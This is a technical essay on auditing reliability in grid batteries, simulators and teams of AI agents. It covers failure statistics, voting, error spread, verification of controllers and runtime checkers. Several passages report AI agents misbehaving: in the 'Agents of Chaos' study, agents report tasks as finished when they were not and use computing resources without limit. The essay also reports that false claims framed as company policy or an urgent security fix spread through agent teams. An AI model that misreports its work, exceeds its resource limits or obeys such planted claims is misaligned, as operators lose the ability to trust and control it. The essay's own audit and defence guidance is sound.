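The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To support a claim that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 runs, the operator needs 3,000 runs without a failure. If the true failure rate were higher, 3,000 runs would all succeed less than 5% of the time. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would need roughly 4,700 runs.

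The operator has to set the number of runs in advance and report every series. Otherwise, it could repeat the test until it gets a series without a failure and report only that one. After a software change, the count should start again unless the operator can show that the change doesn't affect the result.

Live events accumulate too slowly to test most such claims. Showing that the battery plant meets the standard suggested earlier, 99 successful events out of 100, would require 300 events without a miss. At the pace of Puerto Rico's programme, 49 events in one season, that would take about six seasons, and the software would probably change many times before then.

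### Runs that share a cause

Simulation can supply 3,000 runs overnight, but they are rarely independent. Suppose the operator uses the recorded weather from 30 days and runs each day 100 times with different random faults. If *m* runs share each day's weather and the correlation between their results is ρ, the *n* runs are worth roughly:

*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

With ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 275, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. ρ can't be estimated from runs without failures, because there are no failures to correlate. The cautious choice is to assume that weather alone determines whether a run fails and count only the 30 days, which gives a limit of 10%. Adding runs would lower that limit only if they covered new days of weather.

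All the runs also share the simulator's software and assumptions. If its simulated network never delivers a message twice, three million clean runs don't test how the system handles repeated messages. Suppose 2% of real evenings bring conditions that the simulator can't produce. The plant might fail on every one of them, so even 3,000 independent clean runs would support an upper limit of about 2.1% on the failure rate across all evenings.

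### Importance sampling

When a failure needs a rare combination of events, testers can make those events more common in the simulation and correct for it afterwards. This is **importance sampling**. Each failed run *i* gets a weight *wᵢ*, its real probability divided by its probability in the test, and the estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs:

*estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢ*

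For example, suppose the plant can fail only when its main and backup links to the grid operator are both down. Each link is down 1% of the time, independently, so both are down in about one run in 10,000. The testers raise the 1% to 50%, so both links are down in about a quarter of the runs. Each of those runs has a weight of (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004. If 100 of 1,000 runs end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0004 / 1,000, or four in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 2.8 million runs to estimate that rate as precisely.

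The weights are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the two links share a cable duct and are both down once in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. An auditor should ask where each probability came from and recalculate the result without assuming that failures are independent.

### Whether simulators leave out the failures that matter

A common objection is that a simulator includes only the failures its designers thought of, so it misses the serious ones. The Iberian blackout supports this, since the operators had no warning of it from their calculations.

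The ACAS X simulator shows that omissions can also make a system look worse than it is. Its two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model based on radar data from the whole of American airspace, a strong starting point. But the simulator left out the early warnings that make real pilots less likely to manoeuvre suddenly toward another aircraft, so Lee and colleagues consider some of the near-collisions they found even rarer than their model implied. Other simplifications could have hidden failures. The simulated sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay of a few seconds, so the tests could have missed failures caused by bad readings or disobedience.

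Operators can test a simulator by replaying past events that they didn't use to build it. On the last of the six evenings described earlier, during a heat wave, only 80% of batteries responded. A simulator fitted to the first five evenings might predict 92% for that one. Its average error over all six would look small, but the simulator would be wrong by 12 percentage points on the evening that mattered most. The auditor should choose the events to replay and include the worst ones.

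Another check is whether a simulation or test system can reproduce known incidents. Barletta and colleagues compared their injected faults with 81 published Kubernetes failures and recreated many of the same patterns, including one in which an incorrect label made a cluster start new containers endlessly. The comparison is weaker evidence about ordinary failures, which companies rarely publish. For a third check, engineers can run a fault in the simulator before injecting it in a live experiment, then see whether the results agree.

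The objection applies much more strongly to a simulated failure rate than to a single simulated failure. Engineers can take a sequence that failed in simulation and try it on the test system, and if it proves impossible, they have lost only some time. Nobody can confirm a rate of one in 100,000 that way. An auditor who quotes such a rate should list beside it the assumptions that all the runs shared and the real events that the simulator has reproduced.

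## Testing coordinators and units that are AI models

Engineers can repeat a deterministic simulation exactly, but they can't rely on doing the same with AI agents. A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, and one different word early in a plan can change the rest of the plan. A team of agents that schedules the battery plant correctly on Monday may fail on Tuesday with the same forecast, instructions and model.

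Messages in ordinary language can also cause errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) notes that messages between agents usually follow the expected format, but only approximately, and that their meaning can drift over several messages without an obvious error in any of them. Suppose an operator tells a coordinating agent to spare homes that might lose power tonight. That agent asks another to leave out homes in the storm area, and the second agent leaves out the whole county. The plant loses a third of its batteries, even though each message is a fair summary of the one before.

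Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. This weakens the common safeguard of asking several agents and taking a vote.

### What a vote is worth

Suppose five agents are each right 90% of the time, and the team follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is:

*0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.991*

The three terms are the chances that all five, exactly four and exactly three agents are right. If the agents' errors are independent, voting cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.9%. If their errors are identical, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and four of the five agents add cost without improving accuracy.

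Most teams will fall somewhere in between. Suppose that on 30% of tasks the agents all give the same answer, right or wrong, and on the rest their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.9% = 3.6% of the time, about four times as often as with independent errors. A hundred agents would remove nearly all the independent errors, but the 3% from shared errors would remain.

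In this example the 30% is also the correlation ρ between two agents' errors. An auditor can estimate ρ from tasks with known answers. If each agent is wrong on a fraction *e* of the tasks, and two agents are both wrong on a fraction *b*, then:

*ρ = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e))*

If two agents each have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of tasks. If both are wrong on 4% instead, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33.

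*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making agents reliable through redundancy and consensus. An operator who relies on that approach should be able to give the auditor a measured value of ρ. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee a low ρ. In the evaluation mentioned earlier, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure covers only the questions both models got wrong, so it is not a value of ρ.

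### Fourteen ways a team can fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the best-known list of failures in agent teams, which is based on records of seven systems at work. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company, with agents as designers, programmers and testers. HyperAgent repairs code, AppWorld's agents operate services such as Gmail and Spotify, and AG2 is a general framework that the researchers tested on mathematics. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants.

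Six of the systems failed 41% to 87% of their tasks. Each system had its own tasks, so the rates can't be used to tell which one is best. The rates come from benchmarks, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call them failure rates "in production".

Six experts began with more than 150 traces from five systems. They noted each failure they saw and then grouped similar ones, rather than starting from a ready-made list. This took each expert over 20 hours because the traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each.

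Three of the experts then labelled the same traces separately to see whether they agreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the first five traces, the experts' kappa was 0.24. They then rewrote their definitions and scored 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five. The published figure of 0.88 matches the average of those two rounds, so the evidence that people can apply the final definitions consistently comes mainly from ten traces. On the two systems held back from the original analysis, kappa was 0.79.

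A language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled the remaining traces. When its instructions included examples, it matched the experts on 94% of labels. That figure is inflated because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two labellers will often agree on "absent" by chance. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. The model missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and about 17% of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not marked.

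These are the 14 failure modes and their shares of all the failures found, from the version of April 2025:

| Category | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification (41.8%) | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.0% |
| | Disobeying the agent's role | 0.5% |
| | Repeating a step | 17.1% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 3.3% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 9.8% |
| Misalignment between agents (36.9%) | Restarting the conversation | 2.3% |
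| | Not asking for clarification | 11.7% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.2% |
| | Withholding information | 1.7% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 14.0% |
| Verification (21.3%) | Stopping too early | 7.8% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 6.8% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 6.7% |

In one AppWorld trace, a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read that the username was a phone number, but it reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask for more information, and the login kept failing. In a ChatDev trace, the reviewing agent checked little more than whether the code compiled, so a chess program that accepted illegal moves passed every review.

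The shares changed between versions. The April version covered just over 200 traces. By October 2025 the dataset had grown to 1,642, and *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* appeared with it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year. Failures to ask for clarification fell from 11.7% to 6.8% of the total, while incorrect checks rose from 6.7% to 9.1%. A diagram in the April version still showed an older distribution, with verification at 31.4% instead of 21.3%. The distribution evidently depends on which systems, tasks and models the researchers include, so an auditor can use MAST as a checklist but not as a source of probabilities.

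The published failure rates also come from old models, GPT-4o and Claude 3, which their makers have replaced several times since. The original systems had a shared coordinator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) maps MAST onto agents that have different owners and keep their own records. Three of the 14 modes, including lost conversation history, have no counterpart there because they depend on a shared process. There are also new modes, such as a team never discovering that one of its agents has the ability it needs.

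### How one error spreads

MAST shows which failures occur but not how far a single failure spreads. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false statement in teams of three or four agents and counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the standing instructions of the agent that acted first. They built the teams with six popular frameworks. In five of them, every agent repeated or relied on the statement in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

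In two frameworks where workers communicate through a coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while an error planted in a worker reached 10% of agents on average in one framework and 16% in the other.

Developers train models to follow their standing instructions, so the first result is better evidence about the effects of a bad configuration than about those of an agent's own mistake. Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims as ordinary messages, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and wording. A plainly worded claim rarely affected the team's final result, although it did in 47% of MetaGPT's runs on mathematics problems. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it affected the final result in 77 to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32 to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. Tests that use only plainly worded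 errors can therefore make a team look much safer than it is.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model similar to those for infectious disease. In each round, an agent that has adopted the error passes it to each reader with probability β, and an agent drops it with probability δ. While few agents have adopted it, the error tends to grow if:

*βr > δ*

Here *r* is the spectral radius of the network, a number that is larger when more agents read one another's messages. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another's messages, and 2 for a coordinator that exchanges messages with four workers. If β is 0.2 and δ is 0.5, the error grows in the first team, because β*r* is 0.8, which is above δ, and dies out in the second, because β*r* is 0.4, which is below δ.

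The condition doesn't work for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before, because *r* is 0 and the formula predicts no growth. Yet in Xie and colleagues' five-agent chain, a harmless tracer word reached 92% of agents, because each one passed it to the next. For pipelines, an auditor should instead multiply the chances of an error passing each stage. If each agent passes on an error 90% of the time, an error that starts with the first agent reaches the fifth 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time.

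### Larger groups and different structures

Auditors can learn little about groups of hundreds of agents from teams of three or four. Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of 8 to 512 agents on tasks from four benchmarks in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* and recorded more than 1.5 million interactions. They use "cascade" for all the work that follows from one agent's claim, as other agents delegate parts of it, revise it, contradict it or merge it with something else. A large cascade is therefore not necessarily a failure.

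Cascade sizes followed a truncated power law:

*P(x) ∝ x^(−α) e^(−x/c)*

The first factor makes large cascades rare, but much less rare than a normal curve would. With the measured α of 2.22, raising the minimum cascade size tenfold makes cascades only about 17 times as rare over the middle of the range. The second factor cuts off the very largest cascades, because agents have limited memory and budgets. The biggest cascade had 1,320 steps.

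The largest cascade also grew with the number of agents *N*, roughly as *N*^0.85. At that rate, the largest cascade becomes about 1.8 times as large when the number of agents doubles, and about 34 times as large when it rises from 8 to 512. (Venkatesh and Cui describe the increase as nearly a hundredfold, which is inconsistent with their exponent.) An operator who tests 8 agents and deploys 512 will probably see cascades much larger than any in the test.

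Among the runs with the most intense activity, 68% failed. Agents in large groups kept splitting up and disputing the work but seldom combined the results. When Venkatesh and Cui prompted agents to merge their results as this imbalance grew, success rates rose, so poor merging is probably part of the cause, though difficult tasks could also contribute to both the activity and the failures. Their models included GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are small and dated, so the exact exponents may not hold for current models.

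Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, throughout and changed only the coordination structure. Each structure had the same tools and the same 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all resolved after the model's training data ended. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

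| Structure | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Three separate agents, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Coordinator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The market's prices scored 0.152, so no structure beat them. The differences between structures may be due to chance, since none was statistically significant in paired tests, even before correcting for the ten comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming that discussion until agreement performs poorly would take about 500 questions, and most of the other comparisons would need between 1,100 and 2,500. The differences in cost are much clearer. Averaging three separate agents cost a third as much as using a coordinator and scored about the same.

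This is a careful comparison of structures, but it doesn't include a single agent working alone, so it can't show whether any of the coordination was worthwhile. The researchers also switched off web search, and every agent saw the same market data, so the agents had little separate knowledge to combine. Structure may matter more when agents know different things.

*Agents of Chaos*, a study from early 2026, is less controlled and closer to everyday use. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email, chat, stored files and control of a computer, and some of the researchers tried to mislead them. Agents passed unsafe practices on to one another and used computing resources without limit. In several cases they reported a task as finished when the state of the system showed it was not. The study is a collection of cases, so it shows that such failures happen outside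 benchmarks but not how often.

### Whether better models will remove these failures

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough to prevent failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. They tested this by changing ChatDev's design while keeping the same model. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an extra check of the program against the purpose of the task raised it by 15.6 points. The difference between the effects of errors planted in a coordinator and in a worker also suggests that structure matters.

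These results show that structure matters for a given model, but not that a better model would have helped less. When Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a word game that chose a new word each day without a fixed list, it wrote one with a fixed list. They blame the system's design, but a model that follows instructions more closely might have got it right.

Some failures clearly do come from the model. *MASLab* (2025) examined a framework running on Qwen-2.5-14B and found that badly formatted replies caused 57% of its failures on a mathematics benchmark and 53% on a test of general knowledge. A model that followed the format would avoid all of these failures.

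Faulty checking seems more persistent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to agents running on newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. But these percentages don't show how often runs failed. Neither do the shares in MAST, which would stay the same if a better model halved every kind of failure.

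An auditor can directly check whether a new model makes a change of structure unnecessary in a particular system by testing the old and new models in both the old and new structures. Suppose the old model succeeds on 40% of tasks in the old structure and 55% in the new one. If the new model succeeds on 80% in both, the change of structure is unnecessary. If it succeeds on 70% in the old structure and 85% in the new one, the change still adds 15 percentage points, as it did with the old model.

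I expect better models to reduce forgetting, misreading and bad formatting, but not errors that the coordinator lacks the information to detect. For example, if only one agent can read a transformer's limit and it passes on the wrong figure, a better coordinator has nothing to compare the figure with. It might ask for evidence, but somebody still has to give it a second source.

### A test procedure for agent teams

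Suppose five agents prepare the battery plant's evening schedule. One coordinates, three cover the weather, the customers and the local network, and the fifth reviews the schedule. The operator has data from 200 past evenings and a simulator that calculates what each schedule would have delivered.

The auditor should first compare the team with a single agent that has the same model, data and tools. Otherwise, a better result from the team may come from extra information instead of coordination. The team will probably use more computing, so the auditor should also let the single agent try several times, using the same total amount of computing as the team, and take its most common answer. If the single agent does as well as the team, the operator can remove the other agents, which also removes every failure that depends on their messages.

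Each test needs many runs. A team that succeeds in nine runs out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, at 95% confidence. Telling an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 200 runs of each version. The auditor should also repeat each evening several times, because a 90% success rate can mean that every evening fails one time in ten, or that 20 of the 200 evenings fail every time. Retrying helps only in the first case. Some teams learn how to organise themselves, and *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) notes that training data and chance can lead them to settle on different connections. The auditor therefore needs to repeat their training as well as the tasks.

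Next, the auditor makes one agent faulty. For example, the network agent might report a transformer limit of 510 kilowatts instead of 150. The auditor should test the same error in the coordinator and in a worker, worded both as a plain statement and as company policy. The auditor should measure how often the final schedule overloads the street, since an agent can repeat a wrong number without using it. Other runs should correct the error partway through to see whether the team revises work that already depends on it. The auditor should also run tests in which an agent is slow or silent.

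The auditor should also vary the number of agents and how they are connected. One approach might be to test 5, 10 and 20 agents, first with all messages going through the coordinator and then with every agent reading every message. If the operator plans to use 100 agents, the auditor needs to run some tests with 100. Averages can hide the long cascades that Venkatesh and Cui found, so the report should include the longest and most expensive runs.

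Mixing models may reduce shared errors. The auditor can switch the reviewer to a different model and recalculate ρ on the same evenings. But a lower ρ does not help if the second model is much weaker. Three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time are right only 78% of the time by majority vote, which is worse than a single agent that is right 90% of the time.

All these tests should measure what happened to the plant: megawatts delivered, overloaded streets, households left below their reserve and money spent. These figures should come from the simulator or the meters, not from the agents' own reports. Efficiency needs its own measure because MAST leaves it out. In one AppWorld trace, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs that a single request could have returned.

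Auditors can also examine group outcomes to find behaviour that nobody requested. For example, German petrol stations' margins rose after they adopted pricing algorithms. If agents for several battery owners bid against one another, the auditor should compare their prices with those from a simulation in which each agent faces independent bidders.

Test results apply only to the combination of models, instructions, tools and connections that was tested. When a supplier replaces a model, the operator has to run the tests again, even if the new model scores higher on every benchmark.

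### Learned controllers that output numbers

Some proposed controllers for power grids are neural networks that turn measurements into numbers, such as how many kilowatts each battery should deliver. They don't communicate in sentences, and once trained they normally give the same output for the same input. They are also far smaller than language models, so it is sometimes possible to prove that their output will stay within a limit for every input in a given range.

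Such a network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and usually replaces negative results with zero. To prove a limit, the verifier starts with a lower and an upper bound on each input and calculates bounds for each layer in turn. If the inputs lie between *l* and *u*, the weights are *W* and the constants are *b*, the results lie between:

*W⁺l + W⁻u + b* and *W⁺u + W⁻l + b*

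*W⁺* contains only the positive weights and *W⁻* only the negative ones. A positive weight gives its lowest result when the input is lowest, while a negative weight gives its lowest result when the input is highest. The verifier then replaces any negative bound with zero and moves on to the next layer.

Take a tiny controller with one input, a battery's charge *x* in kilowatt-hours, and two neurons:

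- *h₁ = max(0, x − 3)*
- *h₂ = max(0, x − 5)*
- *power ordered = 2h₁ − h₂*

The auditor wants to prove that it never orders more than 5 kilowatts when the charge is between 4 and 6. Over that range *h₁* lies between 1 and 3, and *h₂* between 0 and 1. The order therefore lies between 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 and 2 × 3 − 0 = 6 kilowatts. The upper bound is above 5, so the proof fails.

But the controller never orders 6 kilowatts. That figure combines the highest *h₁*, which occurs only at a charge of 6, with the lowest *h₂*, which occurs only at a charge of 5 or less. The verifier can avoid this mismatch by splitting the range at 5, where the second neuron switches on, and keeping the formulas instead of only their bounds. Below 5, the order is 2(*x* − 3), which lies between 2 and 4. Above 5, it is 2(*x* − 3) − (*x* − 5) = *x* − 1, which lies between 4 and 5. Both parts stay within the limit, so the proof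 succeeds.

Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can give about a billion. Verifiers therefore start with an approximation that takes less computation, enclosing each neuron's output between straight lines, and split only the cases where the resulting bounds are too loose. If a verifier runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which is not evidence that the controller is unsafe.

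The usual test case for neural-network verifiers is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. In 2017 some proofs about these networks took hours or longer, but current tools complete most of those proofs within minutes. Verifiers have also proved properties of image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, but typically only for tiny changes to a particular image. A controller for one battery or substation may need just a few hundred neurons, so proofs that cover a wide range of measurements can be practical. A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to write "a sensible schedule" as a bound on its outputs.

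A simple limit on output rarely needs such a proof, because engineers can add a line of code that reduces any order above 5 kilowatts to 5. Verification is more useful for properties that capping orders can't guarantee, such as never ordering less power when the grid's shortage gets worse.

Proving that a property holds over time is harder, because each order changes the charge that the controller reads next. The verifier has to combine the network with a model of the battery and carry the bounds through every step. If the approximation widens the bounds by 5% a minute, they are almost 19 times as wide after an hour and probably useless. The proof also depends on an accurate battery model and on measurements staying within the assumed range, so a faulty sensor can invalidate it.

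A proof about one controller doesn't rule out thousands of copies responding to the same grid frequency reading in the same second. To check for that, the auditor has to verify or simulate the copies together with the grid they share.

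## Checking decisions while the system runs

A coordinator that has passed every test can still issue a harmful order in conditions the tests didn't cover. Operators therefore put checks between the coordinator and the units. An auditor has to find out which harmful orders those checks would stop, and what the units would do when an order is blocked.

### Following one order

Suppose the battery plant is delivering its 30 megawatts when, at 18:16, readings from 1,600 of the 8,000 batteries stop arriving. Those batteries are still discharging, but by 18:20 the coordinator is counting each missing reading as zero. It calculates a shortfall of 6 megawatts and orders the other 6,400 batteries to rise from 3.75 to about 4.7 kilowatts. If they do, the plant will deliver 36 megawatts.

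A check on the age of the data should catch this, but only if it covers the readings as well as the order, because the order itself is only a second old. The check has to look up the time of every reading used in the calculation and must not treat an old or missing one as zero.

The next check covers physical limits. An output of 4.7 kilowatts is within each battery's 5-kilowatt rating, but checking that rating alone would miss two problems. On a street with 45 of these batteries, where each home uses 1 kilowatt, about 166 kilowatts would flow through a transformer that can carry 150. A typical battery would also reach its owner's reserve at 18:55, five minutes before the event ends.

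The order also adds 6 megawatts in one step. If the operator limits changes to 1 megawatt a minute, the increase takes six minutes, and the missing readings may return before it is complete. The limit has to apply to the total change over a period, or ten orders of 0.9 megawatts could all pass within the same minute.

The order affects 80% of the fleet. A limit on how much of the fleet an order can reach at once might let it reach 800 batteries first, and the rest only after meters confirm the expected effect. AWS promised a similar limit after its health checks removed healthy capacity. Some emergency services need every battery within seconds, so the operator has to test and approve those orders in advance.

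Finally, the operator should know whether the order can be undone. The coordinator can lower the batteries' output within minutes, but it can't return the energy to a household that loses power at 18:50. For AI agents, Gradient Institute suggests checkpoints that can roll a long task back to its last known good state. A checkpoint can't undo a payment or an email, so those actions need stricter checks beforehand.

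The auditor should send this order through the test system and see which check stops it. They should also look for routes around the checks, such as an emergency tool or a manufacturer's platform that can command batteries directly. The checks must run just before the order goes out, because the facts may change after an earlier check.

### Replacing an unsafe order with a safe one

Blocking a bad order may not be enough, because the units might keep following an older order that has become unsafe. **Runtime assurance** solves this by replacing the bad order with a safe one. It pairs a complex controller, which engineers can't fully verify, with a simple checker and a backup controller.

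*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same arrangement works when the "complex controller", in this case the pilot, is software.

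The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which switches between the two controllers. Let *x* be the current state, *u* the complex controller's order and *F(x, u)* the state that would follow. The decision rule is:

*if F(x, u) is in S, send u; otherwise, send the backup controller's order*

The safe set, *S*, contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. A system can be within its limits now and still be outside *S*. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time.

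A battery can be in the same position. Suppose its output can change by at most 1 kilowatt a minute and its owner keeps 2 kilowatt-hours in reserve. It holds 2.2 kilowatt-hours and is delivering 4 kilowatts when the coordinator orders 5. After one minute at 5 kilowatts, it would hold about 2.12 kilowatt-hours, still above the reserve. But to stop, it would then have to deliver 4, 3, 2 and 1 kilowatts over the next four minutes, which would leave it with 1.95 kilowatt-hours. The checker therefore rejects the order, though it would have allowed an order to stay at 4 kilowatts. The backup controller then lowers the output to 3 kilowatts. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes this kind of check as imagining that the complex controller runs for one interval and the safe controller runs from then on.

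The guarantee follows step by step. If the system is in *S* and the checker accepts an order, the next state is also in *S*. If the checker rejects it, the backup controller keeps the system in *S*. Nothing in this argument depends on how the complex controller works, so the operator can replace that controller with an AI model without repeating the proof. But the argument holds only under these conditions:

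- The system starts in *S*, every state in *S* is within the limits, and the backup controller never leaves *S*.
- The predictions are accurate, or *S* includes a margin for their errors.
- The measurements of the current state are correct and recent.
- Every order passes through the checker, the checker finishes in time, and the backup order reaches the unit.

If the battery's charge sensor reads 0.2 kilowatt-hours too high, even a perfect checker will let the battery fall below its reserve. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. An auditor should therefore also cause faults in the sensors, the link and the computer that runs the checker.

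The backup controller can be much less capable than the complex one. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it needs only to maintain or recover safety, not to perform the same functions. However, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the complex controller has only as much freedom as the certified region *S* allows, and they enlarge that region by switching between several safe controllers. If the plant's engineers could prove the backup safe only above 2.5 kilowatt-hours, the 8,000 batteries would lose 4 of their 32 usable megawatt-hours.

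Some backup controllers are too complex to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace verification in advance. The backup controller proposes a complete plan for reaching safety, and a checker tests it. If a new plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks this way to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

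### From one unit to a fleet

Most of these checkers protect one machine. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work on vehicles focuses on goals such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework instead checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission. Checking batteries one at a time leaves a similar gap, because 60 batteries can each pass their own check and together overload the street's power supply.

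*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) closes this kind of gap with contracts between the parts. If each of the 60 homes guarantees to send no more than 2.5 kilowatts to the street, the total can't exceed 150 kilowatts, whatever the coordinator orders. This wastes capacity, because a home can't use its neighbour's share when the neighbour's battery is idle.

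For AI agents, *GURU* (2026) applies the same pattern to a hierarchy. The agents propose actions, validated programs such as solvers provide the trusted alternative, and a rules engine chooses between them. The paper also cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The same concern applies to the battery checkers, because if an update sets the reserve to 0.2 kilowatt-hours instead of 2, all 8,000 will protect too small a reserve.

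The auditor should also check how the complex controller regains control from the backup. If it does so as soon as the system is safe, the two controllers may alternate every minute, and the output of thousands of batteries may rise and fall together. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as ten minutes of normal readings or a decision by an engineer.

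### Auditing fallback behaviour

A unit that can't reach the coordinator or the checker has to act on its own. A robotaxi usually stops in this situation, as Baidu's cars did in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries.

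The Chinese news site 凤凰网 blames the fallback in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reporting that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response of stopping where they were. It adds that cars behind them ran into some of the stopped cars and that one passenger was stuck for nearly two hours. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had resumed service in some outer districts but had still not published the cause.

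The same conflict between one unit and many appears elsewhere:

| Unit | Fallback that protects one unit | Effect when many do it together | Alternative to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Stop in the lane | Roads and emergency vehicles blocked | Leave the lane using the car's own sensors |
| Solar inverter | Disconnect at high voltage | Voltage rises further, as in Iberia | Stay connected through short peaks |
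| Server | Leave service after a failed health check | Remaining servers overload | Limit how many can leave at once |
| AI agent | Stop and wait for a person | A queue of stalled tasks | Finish reversible work and postpone the rest |

To audit a fallback, the auditor should list everything that can trigger it and use the map of shared items to count how many units each trigger would affect. If batteries stop discharging when they lose contact, one household's faulty router removes 3.75 kilowatts, but a failure of the cloud region removes all 30 megawatts during a shortage. If they carry on until the end time in their orders, the plant loses nothing at first, but nobody can stop the batteries on an overloaded street. Each battery therefore also needs limits that it can apply from its own measurements.

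The auditor should compare the count with what the surroundings can absorb. Suppose an operator has ten recovery crews and each takes 20 minutes to move a car. If one car stops, it blocks the road for 20 minutes. If 100 stop at once, the last blocks it for three hours and 20 minutes. The auditor should include only the operator's own crews in this calculation. SFCTA reports that, at the hearing on the San Francisco stoppage, the city and Waymo agreed that they had relied too much on emergency crews to move cars.

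A fallback must also work without whatever has failed. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is more orderly than stopping in place, but cars that have lost their connection can't receive the instruction. A draft Chinese standard would require a vehicle to use its own systems to handle the loss of communication or remote help, according to 凤凰网. An auditor can test this by disconnecting a car in several places, including a tunnel, a junction and the middle lane of a fast road, and then simulating hundreds of cars behaving the same way.

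### Watching a team of AI agents

Engineers can seldom define the set of safe states for a team of agents that researches a question or writes a program, as they can for a battery. One alternative is to have another model read the agents' work as it happens. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) presents such a monitor. After each step, the monitor receives only the record so far and must either let the team continue or raise an alarm that identifies the faulty step and the agent responsible.

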